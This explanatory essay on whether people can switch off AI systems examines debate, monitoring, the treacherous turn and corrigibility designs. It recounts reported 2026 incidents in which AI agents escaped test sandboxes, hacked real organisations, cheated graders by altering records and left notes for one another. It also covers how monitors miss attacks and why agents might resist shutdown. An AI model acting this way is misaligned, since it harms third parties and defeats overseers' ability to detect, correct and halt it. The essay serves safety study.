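Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train systems. Wen and colleagues found that training a model to win approval can make its mistakes more convincing. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained one of Google's Gemini models to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge.

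When the judge saw only the solutions, the model soon learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, so its marks kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it directly for correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but keeping that accuracy matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when a model has started to get worse and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

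The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every debate. Limiting them to 150 words or fewer fixed this, but left less room to explain a subtle fault. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people, too, were easier to persuade when an AI system could write at length. A company that used debate for its network plans would probably also need a limit, and would have to find out whether a fault like the gap between steps 87 and 112 can be explained within it.

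### Trusting the debaters

The reviewer may have no more reason to trust the critic than to trust the defender, since both could be copies of the system she is worried about. She could read the reasoning each system writes before it answers, but this has become a less reliable guide to what a system is doing.

Supporters of debate reply that she doesn't have to trust either system. If she asks a single assistant whether the plan is safe, she depends on its honesty. In a debate, she needs only one of the two to expose the danger, and the critic gains by doing so. She can also check the evidence the critic cites. Suppose that in one case out of five, an assistant withholds a warning about a danger it has detected. If two assistants do this independently, both withhold the warning in only one case out of 25. But two copies of the same model might withhold it in the same cases, and the second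 copy would then add no protection.

Rivalry also requires the systems to care about winning. If both would rather have the plan approved, the critic can raise a weak objection for the defender to answer. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge, and their experiments don't cover this. The company could make such cooperation harder by using a critic from a different developer and preventing the systems from communicating outside the debate. It could also plant known dangers in some plans and check whether the critic reports them, although a system that recognised the tests could pass them and still not report a real danger.

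The experiments on training are somewhat encouraging. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues prompted their model to be misaligned, training still raised its accuracy, and debate gave the best results. But a model that follows bad instructions in a prompt may be much easier to correct than one with hidden aims of its own, because a model with hidden aims could argue honestly during training and change its behaviour later.

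Even two honest rivals can't warn the reviewer about a danger that neither has noticed, such as the forgotten payroll script.

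## Would people notice the danger in time to switch the system off?

If the reviewer and both debating systems overlook the payroll script, the company approves the plan, and the off switch is the only safeguard left. The operator then has to judge whether the agent's behaviour is dangerous, which is much the same problem the reviewer had with the plan, though he has more evidence. He can watch the agent move the script's files to a new server, but if he has never heard of the script, this looks like the work the company asked for.

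The extra evidence helps most when the harm shows at once. If the agent locks everyone out of the network, people will ring the operator within minutes, and he can halt it without knowing what it did wrong. Many ordinary mistakes are noticed this quickly. But the payroll script runs only at the end of the month. If the agent breaks the script and finishes its work on the 3rd, there is no agent left to switch off when the staff go unpaid on the 30th. The company can at least repair the script and pay people late. A faulty backup is worse, because people may not discover the fault until a server fails and they need the files.

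*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes failing to notice how powerful a system has become from failing to notice that its effects are harmful. People who know exactly how powerful a system is may still see no reason to stop it. The essay also points out that early warning can make up for slow reactions, and quick reactions for late warning.

### The incidents of 2026

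Several times in 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing them. The table gives both the date the developer discovered each break-in and the date the public heard that its AI was responsible.

| Incident | Happened | Developer discovered it | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI agent at an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Late September |
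| Anthropic's Claude models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| A fourth Claude incident | January | August | September |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | Late July | September |

In every case in the table, the developer learned of the break-in only after it was over. The shortest delay was nine days, and the longest was at least six months. None of the developers had asked for an attack on a real organisation. OpenAI reports that its agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test by finding the answers online, and that they guessed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. The agent at the Medicare portal was researching medical spending. The Claude and Gemini models were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets, in tests that should have had no internet access.

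Companies often learned of the incidents because of outsiders. Google learned what Gemini had done from Irregular, the firm that ran the test. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement, and found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's review missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the January incident. Anthropic came across these runs in August while gathering records for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

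Telling people took more time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but didn't email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. The agency saw the email the next afternoon, during a daily check of its inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

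Google had known since the end of July, but said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it in September. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, Google's reasons were that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each intrusion itself. That is a reasonable argument about blame, but an announcement also prompts others to check their own systems. Anthropic found its first three incidents within three days of OpenAI's announcement, and the earliest had gone unnoticed since April.

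### Alarms that people explained away

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face attack. On 26 May, agents gained internet access they weren't supposed to have, and around that time an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. On 27 June, a security monitor flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the test.

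On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

People saw the behaviour but didn't recognise the danger, so the first of the five conditions for shutdown wasn't met. This mistake is probably easy to make during a test of hacking skill, because an agent that attacks something may seem to be doing its assigned task. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

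This account of May and June comes from OpenAI. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The decision of 27 June falls outside that period.

Another alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took over part of the system that ran the test. OpenAI did not find evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until the next day.

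### What people stopped and what they couldn't undo

By then, Hugging Face had already ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, as Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It couldn't switch the agents off and didn't know whose they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes closing the weaknesses, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing passwords and keys. An AI-assisted monitor had flagged the attack, and Hugging Face used other AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days.

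OpenAI stopped the test runs and blocked new ones. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling a small amount of traffic.

None of this could return what the agents had taken. Hugging Face could make stolen passwords useless by replacing them, but the agents had also downloaded four private collections of its code. In one of the Claude incidents, the model published a harmful software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security systems removed it, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity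 tests* (Hamit, 2026). The harm at the Medicare portal seems to have been small. The agent read non-public statistics and file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

Some of the models stopped before anyone told them to. Google says that Gemini broke off each intrusion when it recognised a real company, and one of the Claude models did the same. Claude Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was probably real, but carried on. A model that stops itself can end an attack much sooner than an operator who learns about it months later. But this relies on developers having trained the model well, and the off switch is supposed to protect people when they haven't.

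Human review worked in at least one case from the same summer. A maintainer, who decides which changes go into a shared piece of software, rejected malicious code that came from test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute in July. Malicious code can't reach a program's users until somebody accepts it, so the maintainer didn't have to act quickly to stop it. But one rejection doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such code.

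### Nine days of doubling

To see how much a delay can matter, suppose that a harmful system spreads from computer to computer and the number affected doubles every day. If people discovered it nine days late, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack, ten affected computers would have become 5,120, a 512-fold (2⁹) increase. OpenAI's agents didn't spread exponentially, but the attack was still serious because they ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's data-processing system.

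At the same rate of doubling, the five and a half hours between the alarm on 19 July and the first stopped runs would add only about 17%, and half an hour would add about 1.5%. Stopping the system faster therefore helps little if nobody notices the problem for nine days. Further delay would stop making things worse only once the system ran out of computers. Starting from a single machine, that would take about five weeks, which is less time than OpenAI may have needed to discover the Medicare incident.

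### Systems that wait

In all of these incidents, the agents left evidence that somebody could have found sooner. A system might instead behave well until people can no longer stop it. Nick Bostrom called this the treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose a system has goals its developers would reject, and understands that they would change it or switch it off if they knew. While it is too weak to resist them, its best strategy is to be helpful. Once it is strong enough, it no longer has this reason to be helpful and can pursue its own goals openly.

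Bostrom's argument makes a good record much less reassuring. For example, suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that its agent is sound, a 10% chance that it is misaligned and careless, and a 10% chance that it is misaligned and waiting. A careless agent has a 1% chance each day of doing something visibly wrong. After 300 days without an incident, the chance that the agent is careless has fallen to about 0.5%, but the chance that it is waiting has risen slightly, to about 11%. The company can't use this record to distinguish a sound agent from one that is waiting.

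To carry out a treacherous turn, a system needs lasting goals, an understanding of when people could stop it, and enough self-control not to give itself away while they still can. Systems may not acquire all of these at once, and one that tries to deceive people before it is good at deception would give them a warning.

OpenAI's investigation offers some support for this hope. Its models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work so that an automated grader wouldn't notice they had cheated. But they wrote about this openly in their reasoning, and none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors relied on. OpenAI also found little evidence that the models had tried to fool human reviewers.

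However, OpenAI could report only the deception it found. A warning also helps only if developers respond well, since training a model until its attempts to deceive disappear may just teach it to hide them better.

### Switching off whenever in doubt

Perhaps people could switch a system off whenever they are unsure that it is safe, and investigate afterwards. OpenAI adopted a version of this rule after the Hugging Face attack. It expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alarm and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June, such a rule might well have stopped the test.

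OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alarm. It says its current monitoring, in which AI examines the agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made that assessment after learning what had happened. The monitoring also has to leave most harmless work alone.

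A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of safe actions raises 1,000 false alarms for every million of them. If there are also ten dangerous actions and the monitor catches nine, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Pausing for half an hour after each false alarm would take 500 hours, or about three weeks if the pauses didn't overlap.

The company should accept needless stops if they cost less than the harm prevented. Here there are about 111 needless stops for each danger caught, so if each costs £200 in staff time and delay, preventing one harm costs about £22,000. Losing every backup would probably cost much more than that, so the false alarms are worth accepting to prevent it. They aren't worth accepting to prevent the agent from wrongly closing a login that somebody can reopen in five minutes.

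Suppose the company then makes the monitor more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of dangerous actions but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. For every million safe actions, the monitor now raises 9,000 more false alarms and catches on average 0.9 more of the ten dangerous actions. Catching each additional dangerous action therefore means 10,000 more needless stops, which cost £2 million. That is probably too much for an office network, but it could be worth paying to protect a power grid or a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses.

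Stopping a system is also more disruptive in some places than in others. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers its own tests, training and internal work, where a pause mostly delays results. The same rule would be far more disruptive if a hospital were using the system to run its wards. A company can reduce the disruption by holding a single suspicious action until somebody has checked it, instead of halting the whole agent.

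Frequent false alarms can also make people less attentive, as frequent requests for approval do. A strict rule or an automatic shutdown depends less on people's attention, but every false alarm then interrupts the work. Managers who are tired of interruptions may make the monitor less sensitive.

The rule also can't help when nothing makes people doubt the system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test of Anthropic's automated monitoring, which faced the same 40 simulated attacks in each of ten trials. It never caught 20 and caught only 8 every time. It must have caught the other 12 between one and nine times each, so its average catch rate was between 23% and 47%. Running the same monitor again would help with those 12, but probably not with the 20 it always missed. To catch those, Anthropic might have to accept more false alarms or add a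 monitor that checks for different signs.

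## Why might a system resist shutdown, and can it be designed not to?

Even if the alarm comes in time and the operator understands it and sends the halt command, the agent can still prevent the shutdown. The firewall rule described earlier would do this by accident, but many researchers expect capable systems to do it on purpose. Their argument doesn't require a system to fear death or value its own existence.

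An agent that has to reorganise the company's network can't finish if somebody halts it at step 60. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell put it in *Human Compatible* (2019), "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the agent expects a 20% chance of being halted and is otherwise sure to succeed. If it can block the halt command at a 1% risk of spoiling the work, blocking raises its chance of finishing from 80% to 99%. The same calculation applies if its goal is to prove theorems or sell shoes.

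Steve Omohundro had made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his opening example, a chess-playing robot that nobody programmed to misbehave. Omohundro expected that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called such drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 Bostrom gave the idea its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these help with a wide range of final goals and situations. His examples include self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

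An AI with a good goal can still have a reason to resist shutdown. Clark argues that an agent devoted to human welfare couldn't serve that goal by destroying humanity, but it could weaken people's power to override it, because it could do so without harming anyone. For example, it might make itself so useful to an accounts department that nobody dares to halt it. Clark exempts agents that expect human oversight to correct their mistakes, since they have a reason to preserve that oversight.

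But a reason to resist may be too weak to matter. If the network agent expected only a 0.5% chance of a halt, blocking the command, which carries a 1% risk, would lower its chance of finishing. Clark concedes that the argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it isn't enough to predict what a system will do. Clark also reports a dissent by J. Dmitri Gallow, who considered an agent with randomly selected desires. Gallow found some bias towards preserving its desires and keeping its options open, but concluded that people shouldn't think it more likely than not that its choices will promote its own survival.

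### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Thornley (2024) wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The shutdown problem*, he worked out conditions under which an agent is certain to interfere with the pressing. When he writes that an agent "prefers" something, he means only that it acts as if it did.

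Suppose the network agent has three options. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 20% chance that someone will press it. The agent can lower this chance to 5% by trying to prevent a press, or raise it to 90% by trying to cause one. Its choice changes only this chance, not what happens if the button is pressed or if it isn't. Thornley then makes six assumptions about the agent. A "prospect" here is a set of possible futures with a probability for each.

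- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it predicts it would do next.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about the rest of what happens.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
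- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of the one and a lower chance of the other.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects when the button is unpressed to what it expects when it is pressed will always try to prevent the pressing. In the example, the button stays unpressed 80% of the time if the agent leaves it alone, 95% if the agent tries to prevent the pressing, and 10% if the agent tries to cause it. An agent with the opposite preference will always try to cause the pressing.

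Thornley proves two more theorems, which suggest that useful agents will often have such preferences and will give something up to act on them. For example, an agent might have a short life or a long one, discover between zero and five facts in either, and prefer more facts to fewer within each length. If its preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them, then each short life can be exactly as good as at most one long life. The agent therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long life.

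Patience makes the agent willing to sacrifice facts now to avoid being shut down later. If it would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 in the next period, it will also give up 50 now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering those 101. Developers can make agents less patient, but an agent that ignores the future isn't much use.

Developers can only be sure that an agent will leave the shutdown button alone if they design it to violate at least one of the theorems' assumptions.

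### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, another philosopher, Thorstad (2026), disputes the use of Thornley's proof in arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He doesn't dispute the proof itself. Those arguments require agents that resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe, not just agents that sometimes resist. But a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have. For instance, an agent that looks after a company's network would gain little from a catastrophe that destroyed the company. Anyone making these arguments therefore has to show that such agents would care nothing for human welfare, or that their other goals would outweigh it.

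Thorstad also objects that an agent may have many goals at once. Staying on could help it finish the network but conflict with a goal of respecting what people want. What the agent does depends on all its goals and how it weighs them, so we can't predict it just from knowing that self-preservation serves one of them.

His most original objection is that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop, and a request can change what an agent prefers. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but once he tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it, and does. A request gives an agent evidence that carrying on is dangerous. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also see a difference between obeying an order and defying it, even if everything afterwards is the same. This violates the theorem's assumption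 that the agent doesn't care about tampering.

Suppose the agent values finishing its work at 1, stopping at 0 and a disaster at −100, and thinks carrying on has a 0.1% chance of leading to disaster. Carrying on is then worth about 0.9 (0.999 − 0.1), so it carries on. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth about −4 (0.95 − 5), so it stops.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem about training by Krakovna and Kramár (2023). They imagine an agent that behaves perfectly in every situation it met in training, and treat every set of rewards consistent with that behaviour as equally likely. In a new situation, for any set of rewards that favours shutdown, there is an equally likely set that swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. If there are many such states, shutdown becomes unlikely. Thorstad objects that,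 by this reasoning, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have at most an even chance of leaving an unattended albino snake alone. Real systems generalise much better than that, though not perfectly.

Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most possible rewards make it best to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad objects that this result concerns avoiding shutdown, not pursuing catastrophic goals, and that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat. Thorstad also argues that a result about most possible rewards tells us little about how a particular agent will behave.

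### Obedience that is too narrow or too weak

Thorstad shows that the theorems don't establish that a system would resist shutdown when it matters most. But developers need some assurance that it wouldn't, and Thornley had already explained why training may not provide it. Suppose developers lower an agent's reward whenever it blocks someone's path to the shutdown button, until it stops. The agent may have learned to leave shutdown to people, or only to avoid that one kind of interference. In the second case, it could still talk people out of pressing the button, build a decoy or get another agent to block the way. Developers could train against each method, but Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell whether the agent has learned to leave shutdown to people.

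Even a general aversion to tampering may be too weak. It could outweigh every incentive to tamper that the agent meets in training, but not a much larger one that it finds later.

These doubts also apply to Thorstad's dog. A more calculating dog might eat the thing behind a hedge, where nobody would tell the dog to drop it. Similarly, an agent that dislikes disobeying orders but would rather carry on can try to keep people from ordering it to stop, for instance by leaving the deletion of the backups out of the log. An agent with a broader concern for people's wishes wouldn't do this, but developers would have to find out which kind they had built.

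A request also works as evidence only if the agent trusts the person making it. If the agent in the calculation thinks that people mostly order shutdowns by mistake, it may raise its estimate of the chance of disaster to only 0.5%, and carrying on is still worth about 0.5. If it doesn't count the disaster as a loss, no request will change its decision.

Thorstad's case is therefore strong against the claim that almost any capable agent would fight to stay on through a catastrophe, but much weaker as a reason to stop looking for safer designs. Most shutdowns a company would want also have nothing to do with existential catastrophe. For example, deleting the only working backups would not harm most goals an agent might have, so we can't expect those goals to make it stop.

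### Paying the agent for either outcome

One approach is to reward the agent equally whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose it expects 10 points if it carries on with the network and none if someone halts it. Developers could give it 10 points for a halt too, so that it has no reason to spend effort on preventing or causing one.

A fixed reward for shutting down stops working when the agent's prospects change. An agent that finds a shortcut and now expects 12 points from carrying on has a reason to block a shutdown, while one that expects only 7 after a server failure has a reason to cause one. Stuart Armstrong therefore proposed a correcting term that changes with the agent's prospects, so that shutting down is always worth as much as carrying on. This approach is called utility indifference, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined it in *Corrigibility* (2015).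 Thornley points out that such an agent violates his first assumption, because its preferences depend on the options available.

The main defect is that the agent has no reason to keep the button working. If its new firewall rule cuts off the operator's console, the agent loses nothing by leaving the rule in place. If deleting the halt software would free some memory, the agent even has a slight reason to delete it. Soares and colleagues wanted more from a corrigible system, which they said should tolerate or help attempts to correct it, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. Developers could reward the agent separately for maintaining the button, but they would be relying on the agent having learned that aim correctly.

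It is also unclear how to build utility indifference into a modern system. Developers don't write out a language model's goals as a formula, so they have no formula to add a term to. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, note that many proposals for shutdownable agents are hard to implement with machine learning or hard to test on today's agents.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

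An agent that is indifferent between two options stops being indifferent when either one improves. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a lack of preference that can remain after one option improves. For example, someone may pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No numerical scores can represent these preferences, because pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint while mint with chips scored higher than plain mint. Because such preferences are incomplete, theorems that assume an agent can rank all its options don't apply to Thornley's design.

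POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is, roughly, a possible life of the agent, ending in shutdown. A POST-agent ranks many trajectories of the same length but never ranks a longer one against a shorter one. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent will pursue its goals as if it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown at any moment.

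Suppose an agent moves 100 files a day and will run for either one day or two. Blocking the halt command would take the time it needs to move 10 files, but would make a second day more likely.

| | Leave the halt command alone | Block it |
|---|---|---|
| Files moved in a one-day life | 100 | 90 |
| Files moved in a two-day life | 200 | 190 |
| Chance of a two-day life | 50% | 90% |
| Average number of files moved | 150 | 180 |
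| Total a POST-agent compares | 300 | 280 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and blocks the command. A POST-agent adds up the results for each length of life without weighting them by their chances, so it doesn't block the command. This would be true even if its goal were useless or harmful, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

In the example, the POST-agent avoids blocking only because blocking takes time from the work. If a firewall rule speeds up the work and also happens to cut off the operator's console, the total is higher with the rule, so the agent will adopt it. Like utility indifference, POST-agency keeps an agent from sacrificing work to interfere with the button but gives it no reason to keep the button working.

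Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make an agent do what people want or to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. He expects POST to be easier to train than either because it is simpler. Whether an action counts as resistance depends on what people want, since an agent is allowed to avoid an early shutdown by pleasing its user but not by manipulating them. To train POST, developers only have to get the agent to choose at random between options that keep it running for different lengths of time.

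### Training results

Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on small grids. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown, which gave the agent more time. The agent met the same grid 32 times in a row without remembering its earlier choices, and the reward for a coin was

0.9^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *c* is the coin's value, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a life of the length it chose, *i* is the number of the current round, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen this length. If there are two lengths and the agent chose the long life in all four earlier rounds, choosing it again multiplies its reward by 0.9², or 0.81, while choosing the short life multiplies it by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing at random.

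On grids they hadn't seen in training, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.74 and 0.75 out of 1 for usefulness, the share they collected of the coins available in the length of life they chose. They scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, which measures how evenly they chose between different lengths of life. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents with conventional rewards, perhaps because random choices kept them from memorising the training grids. A language model choosing between written descriptions of the options scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

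An online summary also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a harder test, in which language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. The training reduced the average probability that they would do so from 62% to 30% for a Qwen model and from 42% to 23% for a Llama model. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on almost none afterward.

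That is encouraging given that the test was unlike the training, but 30% is far too high for a safeguard. A system with ten independent opportunities to interfere, and a 30% chance of taking each, would have about a 97% chance of interfering at least once. The models were also answering questions about toy worlds, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent with real access to its own halt command would behave.

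Incomplete preferences may also change in use. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post, describes an agent that shifts the timing of its shutdowns without changing their overall chance. It could get itself halted on days when the work is going badly and block the command on days when it is going well, so the operator would no longer decide when it halts. Thornley replied that his agents would already prefer not resisting to resisting, because resisting wastes resources. He argued that trades of this kind can create a preference where the agent had none, but can't reverse one it already has.

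### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that POST-agency makes agents worse at their work. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short life, or press the delay button and collect one worth 4 in a long life. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 4. A POST-agent presses it half the time and averages 3. If the second coin is worth 100, the POST-agent averages 51, which is 49 less than the ordinary agent gets. Both agents still get the top score for usefulness as Cullen and colleagues define it, because that score compares each agent only with the best result for the length of life it chose.

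Thorstad compares this with a bad argument for not paying taxes. The tax-dodger reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail, so he doesn't pay. He ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. In the same way, a POST-agent does as well as it can in a life of any given length and ignores that it could have had a longer one.

Cullen and colleagues agree that the number of coins collected would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness, but they don't reward it because an agent that always chose the longer life would be liable to resist shutdown. Thorstad calls the resulting loss of usefulness a high "safety tax" and thinks that people who overestimate the danger of resistance will accept too large a loss.

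The tax may be smaller outside toy worlds. On the grids, the agent's choices determine exactly how long it runs. In a real office, almost anything it does leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley argues that a POST-agent then has a full set of preferences and works towards its goal without choosing at random. It would still do nothing to protect itself from accidents. If its server were overheating, it would have no reason to spend effort on cooling it merely to keep running. This is a small problem in an office, where a technician can cool the server, but a bigger one on a spacecraft that nobody can reach.

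### Shutdown as the goal

Thornley's theorem also covers agents that prefer to have the button pressed, and some researchers want to build them. Martin and colleagues (2016) described an agent whose rewards are negative while it runs and zero once it has shut down, so it tries to shut down as soon as it can. As *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out, such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful, because it stops instead of working. Goldstein and Robinson (2025), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest having the agent earn its shutdown by doing useful work. The company could promise to switch the agent off once it had done a good job on the network. But the agent might find it quicker to delete files until the operator halted it.

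Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the idea of making shutdown a system's main goal and its work secondary, as a safeguard in case the system turns out to be more capable than its developers expected. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, with an off switch between them. Developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can but deliberately leave weak points in the inner one, so that any capability that would worry them should be enough for the system to get through and reach the switch. For example, if they worry about the system reaching the internet, visiting a particular website could open the inner sandbox. If they worry about manipulation, the system could get through by solving puzzles about how people think that are easier than manipulating the staff.

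In this design, the system wants to shut itself down but can't reach the switch without dangerous capabilities. It continues its work unless it has those capabilities, in which case it escapes and turns itself off. Developers often monitor systems for signs of danger, and a system that wants to keep running has a reason to hide them. A system that wants to shut down has a reason to reveal them, because it must use its dangerous capabilities to reach the switch.

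Conitzer calls the assumptions needed for this to guarantee safety rather strong. Developers must think of every dangerous capability in advance. They must increase capabilities gradually enough to test a system that can escape the inner sandbox before they build a dangerous one. That system must press the switch at once, without first creating other AI systems to make sure it stays off. The developers must then stop building stronger systems.

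The last assumption may be the hardest to meet. A company whose agent keeps switching itself off gets no work from it, and can solve that problem by strengthening the inner sandbox, but doing so removes the protection. The agent might also waste time looking for a way out, though Conitzer expects developers to be able to arrange things so that it soon does better by giving up. He also worries that a system people have come to depend on might work for years and then, after some new discovery, reach its off switch.

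### Knowing when to give the order

Even if an agent never interferes with its shutdown button, someone must still decide when to press it. Conitzer observes that letting people shut a system down works well only if they can judge when to do so and then act on that judgement. His own design moves part of the decision earlier, to when developers list the capabilities they consider dangerous. But it would not deal with an agent of ordinary ability that causes other problems, such as breaking a payroll script.

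In the first section's calculation, shutdown had a 59% chance of working because it depended on five steps that each succeeded 90% of the time. If the agent always obeys a shutdown command, one of those steps becomes certain, but the chance rises only to about 66% (0.9⁴). An operator who doesn't see why deleting the old backups is dangerous will let step 87 finish, even though the agent would have stopped immediately if told to.

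## Should a helpful system defer to a person who knows less than it does?

An agent might pause on its own before step 87 and ask the head of IT whether it can delete the old backups. To give an agent a reason both to ask and to accept the answer, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a system that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. Such a system has a reason to defer, which means letting her decide whether it acts or stops, because her decision is evidence of what she wants. But this reason can disappear if the system trusts its own judgement more than hers, and a system more capable than people will often have grounds to do so.

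### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game described in the first section, the robot has three possible moves, and it always receives the same payoff as the person. If the action is worth *U* to her, the payoffs are:

| | She allows the action | She switches the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| The robot waits for her | *U* | 0 |
| The robot acts at once | *U* | *U* |
| The robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

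She knows *U*, but the robot has only a range of guesses about it. Its incentive to wait, Δ, is the average payoff it expects from waiting minus the best average it can expect without asking:

Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Here E is an average over the robot's guesses, and π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets an action worth *U* go ahead. If the robot doesn't ask, it can either act, which is worth E[*U*], or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

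Suppose she judges perfectly, so she allows the action if *U* is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. A robot that waits then gets *U* when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. Neither acting nor switching itself off would do better in either case, so Δ is never negative. If the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, Δ is positive and waiting is better than either alternative.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Russell. Rob, a robot assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure she wants the hotel.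 Asking is then worth 40.5 on average and booking without asking is worth 40, so asking is only slightly better.

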